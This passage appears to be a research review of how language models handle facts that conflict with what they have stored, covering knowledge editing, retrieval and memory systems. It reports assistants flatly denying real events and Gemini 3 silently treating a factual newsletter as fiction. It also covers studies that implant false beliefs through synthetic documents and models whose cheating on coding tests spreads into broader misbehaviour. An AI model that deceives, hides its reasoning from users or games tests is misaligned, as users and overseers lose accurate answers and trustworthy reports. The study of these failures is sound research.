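To find each model's gaps, the researchers split every question into the facts it requires, about four or five on average, and asked the model about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent one. Otherwise they counted it as missing and supplied it later. This procedure does not separate ignorance from conflict. A model that gives ten different guesses about the prime minister has no consistent answer for the new fact to contradict, but it is counted the same as one that answers "Sunak" every time. In MATH, a missing fact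 is usually an error in the working rather than outdated knowledge.

Each model then answered the full questions twice, once closed-book and once with its missing facts added after the question. To pass, it had to give the right answer and show reasoning that agreed with every required fact, as judged by GPT-5-mini. The table gives the percentage of questions passed.

| Model | WIKI: closed-book | WIKI: facts supplied | CODE: closed-book | CODE: facts supplied | MATH: closed-book | MATH: facts supplied |
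|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 7.3 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 63.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

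The supplied facts helped Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini greatly on WIKI but barely helped Llama. The Llama result is hard to explain by reliance on stored knowledge alone, since all 12 models in ConflictBank mostly followed a single passage that contradicted their stored knowledge. The prompt format may have contributed. The gains on CODE and MATH were small, partly because the models had already stored more of the required facts.

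#### When supplying facts made results worse

Feng and colleagues stress that correct facts can lower performance, but when they simply added the facts to the prompt, every drop in the table was within the margin of error. The clear drops came from more elaborate methods, such as MeLLo, which breaks a question into parts and looks up each part in a store of new facts. MeLLo reduced Llama 3.2 11B's pass rate on MATH from 34.8% to 20.3%, and Qwen3 8B's from 68.8% to 49.5%. Because MeLLo also changes how the model reasons, the new facts may not have caused these drops.

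Qwen3 also scored lower when the researchers supplied the facts and let it think for longer. The 1.7B model's pass rate on MATH fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, yet its share of right answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. It solved more problems, but its reasoning, according to the judge, left out or contradicted required facts. On CODE, however, Qwen3 8B's share of working programs fell from 39.7% to 32.1%. Feng and colleagues report no closed-book run with longer thinking, so either the facts or the longer thinking could have caused this drop.

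Supplying more facts at once did lower Qwen3 1.7B's pass rate on WIKI, from 83.6% when the prompt held the missing facts for one question to 22.2% when it held them for 500. GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate stayed at 70.8%. Since most of those facts had nothing to do with the question, this largely tests how well a model finds the relevant ones.

#### Failing to take in a fact, or reasoning badly with it

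For each required fact, the researchers recorded whether the model's reasoning agreed with it and, if not, whether the model had already missed an earlier fact. In the Messi example, a model that reverts to Barcelona at the first step has missed the first fact, which then leads it to the wrong city. A model that writes "Inter Miami" but places the club in Barcelona has missed the second fact. Across the three scenarios, 7.9% to 14.6% of facts were the first the model missed, and another 7.6% to 32.2% were missed after an earlier one. Models also missed facts they had given correctly when asked directly.

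A model can take in every fact and still get the answer wrong. This was rare on WIKI, where Qwen3 4B agreed with every required fact on 82.6% of questions and passed 80.5%. On CODE, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used every required function correctly on 77.0% of questions but passed only 40.6%, so nearly half of those programs failed. These failures probably come from other difficulties of programming rather than from the conflict. GPT-4.1-mini had a similar failure rate closed-book, using every required function correctly on 71.9% of questions and passing 35.9%.

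A model can also answer correctly even when its reasoning doesn't agree with all the new facts. With the facts supplied, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34.0% of WIKI questions correctly, but its reasoning agreed with all the facts on only 13.2%. An outdated belief can lead to the right answer by luck. If a player moves from Real Madrid to Atlético Madrid, a model that uses the old club still names the right city.

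Feng and colleagues also trained the models on the missing facts. Training on the facts for one question at a time left Qwen3 1.7B with a pass rate of 4.8% on WIKI, compared with 83.6% when the same facts were in the prompt. When they trained Qwen3 4B on the facts for 500 questions, its pass rate fell to zero on WIKI and CODE, but not on MATH.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editors such as ROME and MEMIT treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A weight matrix *W* turns a key *k* (the activations for "Messi") into a value *Wk*, which later layers use to produce the name of Messi's club. The editor computes a change Δ so that (*W* + Δ)*k* gives the value for Inter Miami.

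In the simplest version, Δ = *rk*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*), where *r* is the new value minus the old one. For any other key *k*′, the output then changes by *r* × (*k*·*k*′)/(*k*·*k*). The edit pushes every other fact in direction *r*, by an amount that depends on how similar its key is to Messi's. His nationality has a similar key, so it may change when it shouldn't. A fact with a very different key stays the same even if it depends on his club. If the edit does move a related fact that should become "Miami", it pushes that fact towards "Inter Miami" instead.

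Researchers call these side effects ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured them for five editors on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On average, the edits updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with them, but also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Facts with keys closer to the edited one were disturbed more often, as the formula predicts, although this is only a correlation. AlphaEdit, a newer editor, updated more of the facts that should have changed than ROME did (66.8% against 60.5%), but also disturbed more of those that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%).

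Whether a model applies an edit depends on how a question refers to the subject. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the standard tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should now give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does, and it should name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name the same mother. *SUIT* (2025) reports such tests for 100 edits. AlphaEdit scored 100% when the question used another name for the subject, 48% when it asked for a fact that follows from the edit, like the sibling's profession, and 0% when it used a description from which the model had to identify the subject. Two other editors also scored 0% on the questions with descriptions, which may partly reflect the test itself.

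### Contradictory facts and merely new ones

Ordinary training can also damage unrelated facts, and contradictions may make the damage worse. For *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing. The smallest GPT-2 still recalled about 93% of the original 2,000. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to contradict other facts learned earlier. Recall of the 2,000 unrelated facts fell below 60%, even with 10 to 100 contradictions.

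They also tried changing only neurons that earlier training had barely used. This kept recall above 98% when the facts were merely new, but it didn't prevent the damage from contradictions.

Spotting contradictions before training could help avoid this harm. Clemente and colleagues calculated how training on each statement would change the model's weights, without actually changing them. A simple classifier used summaries of these calculations and of the model's activations to sort statements into familiar, new and contradictory. It was right 94.7% of the time for an ordinary pre-trained GPT-2 and 99.5% for one they had trained on the familiar facts. However, the new facts were about invented people, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", so the classifier may have learned to recognise strange names. Real news about a well-known person would be a harder test.

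The difference between new and contradictory facts may also be less clear than it looks. Full training took twice as many passes to teach contradictions as to teach new facts, so it probably changed the weights more. Training on new facts can lead to false answers too, which *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes to the model forgetting facts it previously knew well.

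Forgotten facts may still be in the weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on biographies of two groups of invented people, then on biographies of new people whose details came from the same range as the second group's. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new people continued, although the model never saw the first group again. Recall later declined slowly and permanently.

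They explain this with a small model of memory. The keys for all the facts have something in common, so learning the new answers shifts every old fact's activations in one shared direction. This makes the new answers more likely everywhere and hides the old ones, but the old facts keep their positions relative to each other. When Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight change in a pre-trained language model, its recall of old facts came back. They didn't test contradictory facts, but some of the damage Clemente and colleagues found might be reversible, because they measured accuracy, which doesn't distinguish hidden facts from erased ones.

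In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on 20 facts, one after another, that mostly contradict models' stored knowledge. One was that an invented metal, Zorvathine, melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the training data was either the same statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

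Repetition produced the footballer problem again. The model could often state that Zorvathine melts in the cold but couldn't work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen. Across all question types, its score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when stating the fact was enough than when it had to answer the exact question. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. This may be one reason training helped so little in TRACK.

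After learning all 20 facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones if trained by repetition and 46% if trained on varied examples. The difference depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, not on how they had taught the one being tested. The model still retained some of what it had learned about the old facts. In 54 cases where a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of that fact's statement remained. Most of the wrong answers came from facts the model had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues note that repetition also changed the weights more, which could account for some of the difference.

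### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model that repeats an implanted fact may still abandon it when questioned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They introduced the facts to Llama 3.3 70B through a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

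The first test was whether the model used the fact in other tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Models given the fact in a prompt or trained on documents usually passed this test, while those edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed. The next tests challenged the model by telling it that it had learned something false or by having a second model argue with it for four turns. Only the models trained on documents generally continued to treat the fact as true, and even they were less consistent about the most blatant falsehoods. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

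The researchers also trained probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed every false claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. They may have responded to writing style rather than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

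Later studies found problems that these tests miss. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training on synthetic documents can make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. After the training, the probability Qwen3 14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents had nothing to do with him. Starting each document with a special marker roughly halved the average belief in fictional things, but also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach. Slocum and colleagues used such a marker, so their models may have been less affected. Nutter and colleagues also got a smaller effect (25% for Harry Potter) by training the model's base version and adding the resulting weight change to the finished assistant.

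Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a new belief replaces an old association. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often start to misbehave in other ways, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as acceptable, and the model then did well on belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. But when they taught it to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. The old association still seemed to govern what the model learned next. Documents that linked cheating to specific ethical views, where there was no earlier association to override, steered later behaviour as intended.

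### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared putting a false fact in Qwen3 8B's prompt with training the model on documents about that fact. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Using a method similar to the logit lens, they also counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. These words were much more common with a false fact in the prompt than without one. They were rare in the model trained on the fact, though that model still registered other false facts as false. The word count is only a rough sign of disbelief, but it suggests that a prompt leaves the stored fact in place, while training can change what the model compares new claims with.

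Training experiments can therefore test things that a prompt cannot, such as whether the old fact survives when nobody mentions the new one, and how the change affects the model's other stored knowledge. They also show that correcting a model through training can replace a fact only partly, as with the inverse cube law. Both versions then stay in the weights as an intra-memory conflict, which can't be removed by deleting text the way a mistake in a prompt can.

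## Real documents and systems in use

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the conflicting text themselves. Real documents are usually longer and messier, and one that contradicts a model's stored knowledge may well be right.

### Real passages that correct a model

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual experiment by using questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory. They drew the questions from six public collections and gave the model the original passage containing the right answer. For example, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 received a passage in which he caught cholera. A separate program removed questions whose passage didn't contradict the model's answer.

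The three main models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, are now about three years old. They repeated their old answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Longpre and colleagues, who used substituted names, had found rates of up to 20% on one of the same collections and up to 75% on another. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore their documents is not a significant problem in practice.

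Llama 2 and Mixtral gave the right answer in only about 77% of cases. In roughly a fifth of cases, they replaced the old answer with a different wrong one. An answer counted as unchanged only if it matched the old one exactly, so some of these errors may be the old answer reworded.

The stored answers, like the passages, differed from those in earlier work. A wrong closed-book answer is often a guess, and the models in *ClashEval* were more likely to drop answers to which they had assigned a low probability. An outdated fact, such as the name of a former prime minister, was once correct and may be much harder to override, so the low rates might not apply to such facts.

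Models kept their old answer more often when it appeared in the passage. One question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé, the model's old answer, as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the old answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the passages that did not change its answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all passages.

The researchers tested whether the old answer caused these failures. Blanking it out reduced the rate of old answers by up to 1.8 percentage points, but accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so the models mostly switched to other wrong answers. The researchers also tried adding the old answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On one collection, this raised Llama 2 7B's rate of old answers from 0.4% to 12.0% and cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 77.3%. Any plausible name next to the question might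 distract the model, so adding a wrong name it had never given would help show how much of this effect comes from memory.

The effect matters especially for updates, because a text about a change often includes the old information. An article about a new prime minister will usually name the previous one.

### Search results and health pages that disagree

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found that Google returns conflicting answers to a quarter of unambiguous questions. They had people read up to ten results for each of 1,510 questions and note every answer the results supported. GPT-4o mini's answers exactly matched the reference for 54.1% of questions without a conflict and 42.5% of those with one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 53.1% and 35.8%.

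The conflict may not explain the whole difference. Almost 40% of "how" questions had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of "who" questions, and "how" questions may be harder anyway. The readers decided which answer was correct, most often because the most results supported it, so a model that correctly sided with a minority could lose points. Keeping only results from trusted sites didn't improve GPT-4o mini's score.

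*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) has a firmer standard of truth because it uses a public collection of health questions that experts had answered from scientific evidence. The collection also includes web pages, and the experts recorded whether each page supported or opposed the treatment. One question is whether coffee can help people lose weight. The evidence suggests it can, and the test pairs a page that recommends green coffee with one that dismisses the idea.

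The researchers paired a "yes" page with a "no" page on the same question and used each page only once, which gave 920 pairs for 81 questions. The pages average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" when given no page, the correct page, the incorrect page, or both pages in either order. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each model with "Meditron" or "BioMed" in its name is a medically trained version of the model in the row above it.

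| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| BioMed-Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 | 48.3 | 35.2 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
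| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would score higher than both of the smallest models in every column. It would also score within about ten points of the other models when they had no page to read.

An incorrect page lowered the accuracy of every model except BioMed-Llama. The lower accuracy is hard to call a failure, because the models had instructions to answer from the text they were given, and a model that followed them would get every question with an incorrect page wrong. A high score on these questions can mean that the model detected the misinformation, or just that it did not follow its instructions.

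The results with both pages are more informative, since the instruction doesn't favour either page. According to the paper's text, every model did worse with both pages than with none, but its table contradicts this. GPT-4o did better with both pages in either order, and GPT-4.1 mini did better when the correct page came first. GPT-4o scored 13 points lower when the incorrect page came first, although the order doesn't indicate which page is right. Yang and colleagues found a similar bias towards the first document.

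Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training helps models use correct pages and resist incorrect ones, but only some of their results support this. Meditron3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 21 points with the correct page and 23 with the incorrect one, even though the two score within three points of each other on three standard medical benchmarks. The medically trained Qwen model also gained from correct pages, but it did 13 points worse than ordinary Qwen with incorrect ones, perhaps because training made it more likely to follow any page.

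The paper also concludes that models fail more often by sticking with a wrong answer from memory than by accepting a false page. Llama 3.1 8B stayed wrong in 66.5% of the cases where it had started wrong and then read the correct page. It switched to a wrong answer in 58.7% of the cases where it had started right and then read a false page. But it started right far more often than wrong, so false pages caused many more errors overall. Out of all 920 pairs, it switched to a wrong answer after the false page in 40% and stayed wrong despite the correct page in about 15%.

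A model that still answers a yes-or-no question wrongly after reading a page may have misread the page rather than relied on memory, since both produce the same wrong answer. Misreading was evidently common, because Llama 3.1 8B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.3% of cases after reading the *correct* page. This fits Kortukov and colleagues' finding that most errors were new ones.

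The test has only 81 questions, so a few with many pairs could sway the results, and the small differences between models deserve little weight. The researchers also chose an equal number of pages on each side, so the test can't show how often a health search returns false advice.

### Code from an older version of the project

Programming assistants often fetch existing code from a project before they write new code. If the index they search is out of date, they may fetch code that is no longer in the project. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such outdated code using 17 functions from five well-known Python projects, including Flask and Requests. A developer had changed which arguments each function takes, and the model had to write a short piece of code that calls the function. The prompt did not include any information about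 which version was current.

When the prompt included the current version of the function, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote the correct call in all 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 15. When it included only the old version, Qwen wrote an outdated call in 15 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13, and the two models got only one call right in total. The outdated calls usually left out an argument that the function now requires. When the prompt included neither version, neither model wrote any outdated calls, but each got only one of the 17 right.

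So the models had almost no stored knowledge of these functions for the old code to contradict, like a model facing a legal question whose answer it has never learned. The obsolete version came from the explicit store, whereas in Bae and colleagues' experiments the obsolete function came from the model's memory and the prompt contained the correction. A model that didn't know the current version had no way to tell that this one was obsolete.

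The models made no outdated calls when given only the current version. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't simply copying what they saw, but copying would produce the same result. The runs with both versions are better evidence against copying. Outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini, whichever version came first. If the models had copied one at random, about half of the calls would have been outdated. Perhaps the code around the call hinted at which version was current.

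The researchers describe their test as an upper bound, since the prompt asked the models to use the retrieved code. In their earlier trials, strong models could ignore outdated code when the task specified a version. The researchers suggest labelling each snippet with its date or version and rebuilding the index when the project changes, though they didn't test either. The seventeen cases show that old code can mislead these models, but they are too few to give a precise rate. The researchers also checked the calls by matching text patterns, without running the programs.

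### Assistants that deny recent events

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, *Wired* asked several assistants about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined these replies in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article "AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?" (2026).

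*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour, because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagrees. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the errors to the software that decides whether a question needs a search. Companies don't run a search for every question because searches are slow and expensive. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power. The Tow Center considers such a failure a product defect, since these companies advertise up-to-date answers.

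This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. By 5 January there was much more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted the search software. If the explanation is right, the first reply involved no conflict between documents and memory, because the model had only the user's claim and no documents.

The same week, Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. ChatGPT made a false claim about recent history and stood by it.

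Models have also rejected the current date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. His own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The model would not accept that it was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images, it called them fakes and pointed to details as supposed proof. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once it was on, the model searched and accepted the date. Karpathy thought that an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, may have contributed.

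Other reports suggest that this problem was not limited to one early version. In April 2025, a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. According to the post, the model's output had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. When the user questioned this, its reply included an apology, then placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a factual newsletter about AI. In its reasoning, the model decided to treat the newsletter as fiction set in 2025. Its system prompt gave the correct date, but the model took that as part of the fiction. It then returned its edits without mentioning any of this, so a user who read only the answer would not have known to correct it.

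Developers can keep a model from denying particular facts by putting those facts in the system prompt. Anthropic gives Claude the current date this way at the start of every conversation on its website and apps. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, so companies that build on Claude have to supply such facts themselves.

The prompt for Claude 4.6 also included a line stating that Donald Trump was the current president. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. The model confused a true claim with a similar false one. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, which has a later cutoff. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, describes a more recent dispute over export controls. It includes instructions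 to confirm the events and to check for newer information when search is available. This approach works only for events that Anthropic has thought to include.

These reports don't show how often assistants deny true events, because people post strange replies rather than ordinary ones, and asking again may produce a different reply. But one well-documented case can prove that a failure can happen in a finished product, which a laboratory test of a model on its own cannot do. It can also reveal a cause that such tests leave out, such as a search that never ran.

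Larger surveys do give rates, but for broader kinds of error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure covers mistakes of every kind, so it isn't a rate of denial. To measure denial, researchers would have to put a large sample of true and false claims about recent events to the assistant, several times each, both with and without search.

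### Whether a model should doubt until it has searched

The opposite failure occurred in May 2024, when AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results, recommended putting glue on pizza. The advice came from a forum joke that the search had retrieved. The model would probably not have recommended glue without the joke, though we have no answer generated without search results to confirm that. More searching might not have helped, because the joke came from a search.

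Mistakes like this one are a reason for models to doubt what they are told. Users and web pages often make false claims, and a model that accepts them all is easy to fool. In KC-Bench, most agents already let users' false beliefs pass more than half the time. When a search takes seconds, it is reasonable to check a surprising claim, such as that one country has seized another's president, before accepting it. Gemini also had some reason to doubt Karpathy's images, since AI can produce convincing fakes. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether such suspicion is a side effect of training models to resist attackers, who often try to convince a model that it is in an unusual situation. That is only a guess, as is Blair's suggestion that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on test questions that it treats everything as a test.

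The case against these models is that they went beyond expressing doubt and claimed, without evidence, "That didn't happen." A model trained on text up to September 2024 will have no record of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place, so the missing record shouldn't change the odds. A missing record would be good evidence against a claim that the same thing happened in 2015, because the training text would mention such a famous event many times. ChatGPT's reply makes sense only if no time has passed since training, which is a poor assumption for a product that people use for months or years afterwards.

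Confident denials can also harm the user. Perplexity's reply was accurate for the date it gave, "late 2025", but it also implied that someone had deceived the user. CJR warns that such replies may persuade people that they have been manipulated when they haven't.

The arguments for doubt support a more modest reply. The model could say when its training data ends and that it has no record of the event, then search before saying whether it happened. If it can't search, it should leave the question open. This would have avoided the error about Maduro with little downside.

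Search helps only if the model accepts what it finds. Gemini 3 accepted the current date once Karpathy let it search, but another user in Mowshowitz's review reports that it sometimes doubted search results too. A model can't be corrected by documents if it treats every one that contradicts it as fake, but if it trusts every search result, it will repeat jokes as fact.

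## Checking new information against a domain knowledge graph

A model that judges a claim while answering a question can rely only on its memory and its search results. People who maintain an explicit knowledge store can compare each new text with the store before adding it, which gives them time to check a date or ask an expert. Any error they catch then can't affect later answers. Knowledge graphs seem well suited to this comparison because a program can compare two triples more easily than two pages of prose.

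### The steps of a check

Suppose a graph holds the triple (adults with high blood pressure, treatment target, below 130/80), and a new document gives the target as below 160/100. A full check has five steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns the new sentence into a triple, ideally with its date, source and patient group.
2. **Match.** The system finds the node that the triple is about, so that "hypertensive adults" and "adults with high blood pressure" count as the same group.
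3. **Fetch.** It looks up related facts, such as those with the same subject and relation.
4. **Test.** A fixed rule or a language model decides whether the old and new facts can both hold.
5. **Resolve.** The system updates the old fact, rejects the new one, keeps both with conditions, or asks a person.

The result of the fourth step depends on the relation. A reading of 120/75 is below both limits, so the two figures conflict only if the graph lists "treatment target" as a single-value relation, meaning each group of patients has one target at a time. Under a relation such as "recommended drug", a second value can be added without conflict. The date and the patient group can also change the result.

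| What the new text gives | How it compares with the stored target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 160/100, with no date or group | Same group, different value | Conflict: check the source or ask a person |
| Below 160/100, in a manual from the 1980s | Same group, older fact | Keep 130/80 as current and store 160/100 as historical |
| Below 160/100, in a newer guideline from the same body | Same group, newer fact | Replace 130/80 and record when it stopped applying |
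| Below 160/100 before surgery | Different group | Keep both, each with its group |

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) submitted pairs of contradictory facts to MemClaw, a commercial memory service made by a company where several of them work. Their first relation, "deployment region", wasn't on MemClaw's list of single-value relations, so the service skipped the check without a warning. With a listed relation, it caught the contradiction in all 90 cases where both facts had been stored.

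However, MemClaw caught only 98 of the 200 cases, because a filter for duplicates had already rejected 206 of the 400 entries. "The region is A" and "the region is B" are nearly the same text, so the filter probably rejected some contradictions as duplicates. The test sentences also varied little, which may account for some of the rejections. The filter could also wrongly reject one of two guidelines that differ only in the target figure.

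When MemClaw finds a contradiction, it marks the older entry as outdated. This works if new entries are usually corrections, but a new entry with a typing error would replace a correct older one.

"Older" can also mean two things. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes when a fact holds from when a system records it. If someone scans a 1980s manual today, its target is the newest record but the oldest fact, and a system that compares only recording times would adopt it. Graphiti, the graph engine behind the memory service Zep, stores both times. It records when the old fact stopped being valid instead of overwriting it, so users can still look up which target applied in 2016.

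*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that retires old facts in this way by a fixed rule. For comparison, the researchers had a language model check whether each retrieved fact was relevant to the question. This took about eight times as long and didn't solve the problem of outdated facts, because an old target is as relevant to a question about targets as the current one.

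Patient groups are harder to handle because extraction may have dropped the condition under which a triple holds. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the conflicting triples and the passages they came from. The model can keep, discard or modify each triple, for example by adding a date or scope to the relation. It could change "treatment target" to "treatment target before surgery", which would remove the conflict.

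*MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also goes back to the source passages, and uses three separate agents for extraction, detection and resolution. In its example, one document gives Isaac Newton's year of birth as 1643 and another gives 1645, and the resolution agent keeps 1643 after checking the passages. A document that gave 1642 would be a harder test, because Newton was born on Christmas Day 1642 by the calendar then used in England and in January 1643 by the modern one. Both years are right if the graph records which calendar each year uses.

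### MOSAIC and the hypertension guidelines

Zhao and colleagues built a check of this kind into MOSAIC, a memory system for AI agents. MOSAIC stores short descriptions rather than strict triples, and links those that occur in the same part of a conversation or have similar meanings. When a new entry arrives, MOSAIC retrieves the most similar stored entries, and a language model compares the new entry with each. If the model finds a numerical, semantic or logical contradiction, MOSAIC updates the old entry when the new evidence is more authoritative, rejects the new entry when the old evidence is stronger, or flags both for human review.

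The paper gives no rule for deciding which evidence is more authoritative. Elsewhere, it describes keeping both values and using the one with the higher confidence score. That score depends on how directly someone stated the value, how precise it is, and whether it agrees with earlier values. A false target of 160/100 can be stated as directly and precisely as the true one. Disagreement with earlier values would lower the scores of a false target and a genuine update equally.

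To test the check, Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in hypertension guidelines and had seven memory systems read the altered text. Numerical errors were wrong doses, thresholds and laboratory ranges, including the 160/100 target. Semantic errors reversed advice, for example by ruling out ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drug, for patients with chronic kidney disease. Logical errors were pairs of rules that can't both apply, such as one that prescribes a drug when a measure of kidney function is below 30 and another that forbids it below 45. The table shows how many errors each system detected.

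| System | Numerical (of 14) | Semantic (of 13) | Logical (of 23) | All (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 9 | 9 | 15 | 33 (66%) |
| A-Mem | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 (14%) |
| OpenAI's memory | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 (14%) |
| MemGPT | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 (6%) |
| Mem0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (4%) |
| LangMem | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Zep | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (2%) |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the graph may not be the cause. MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from 2026, while the other systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In MOSAIC, the language model decides whether two entries conflict, so a better model could raise the score without any change to the memory. Running every system on the same model would separate the two effects.

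Zhao and colleagues also write that the other systems have no conflict check. If so, the test mainly shows that a system that looks for contradictions finds more of them than systems that don't. The same could be true of a check that doesn't use a graph.

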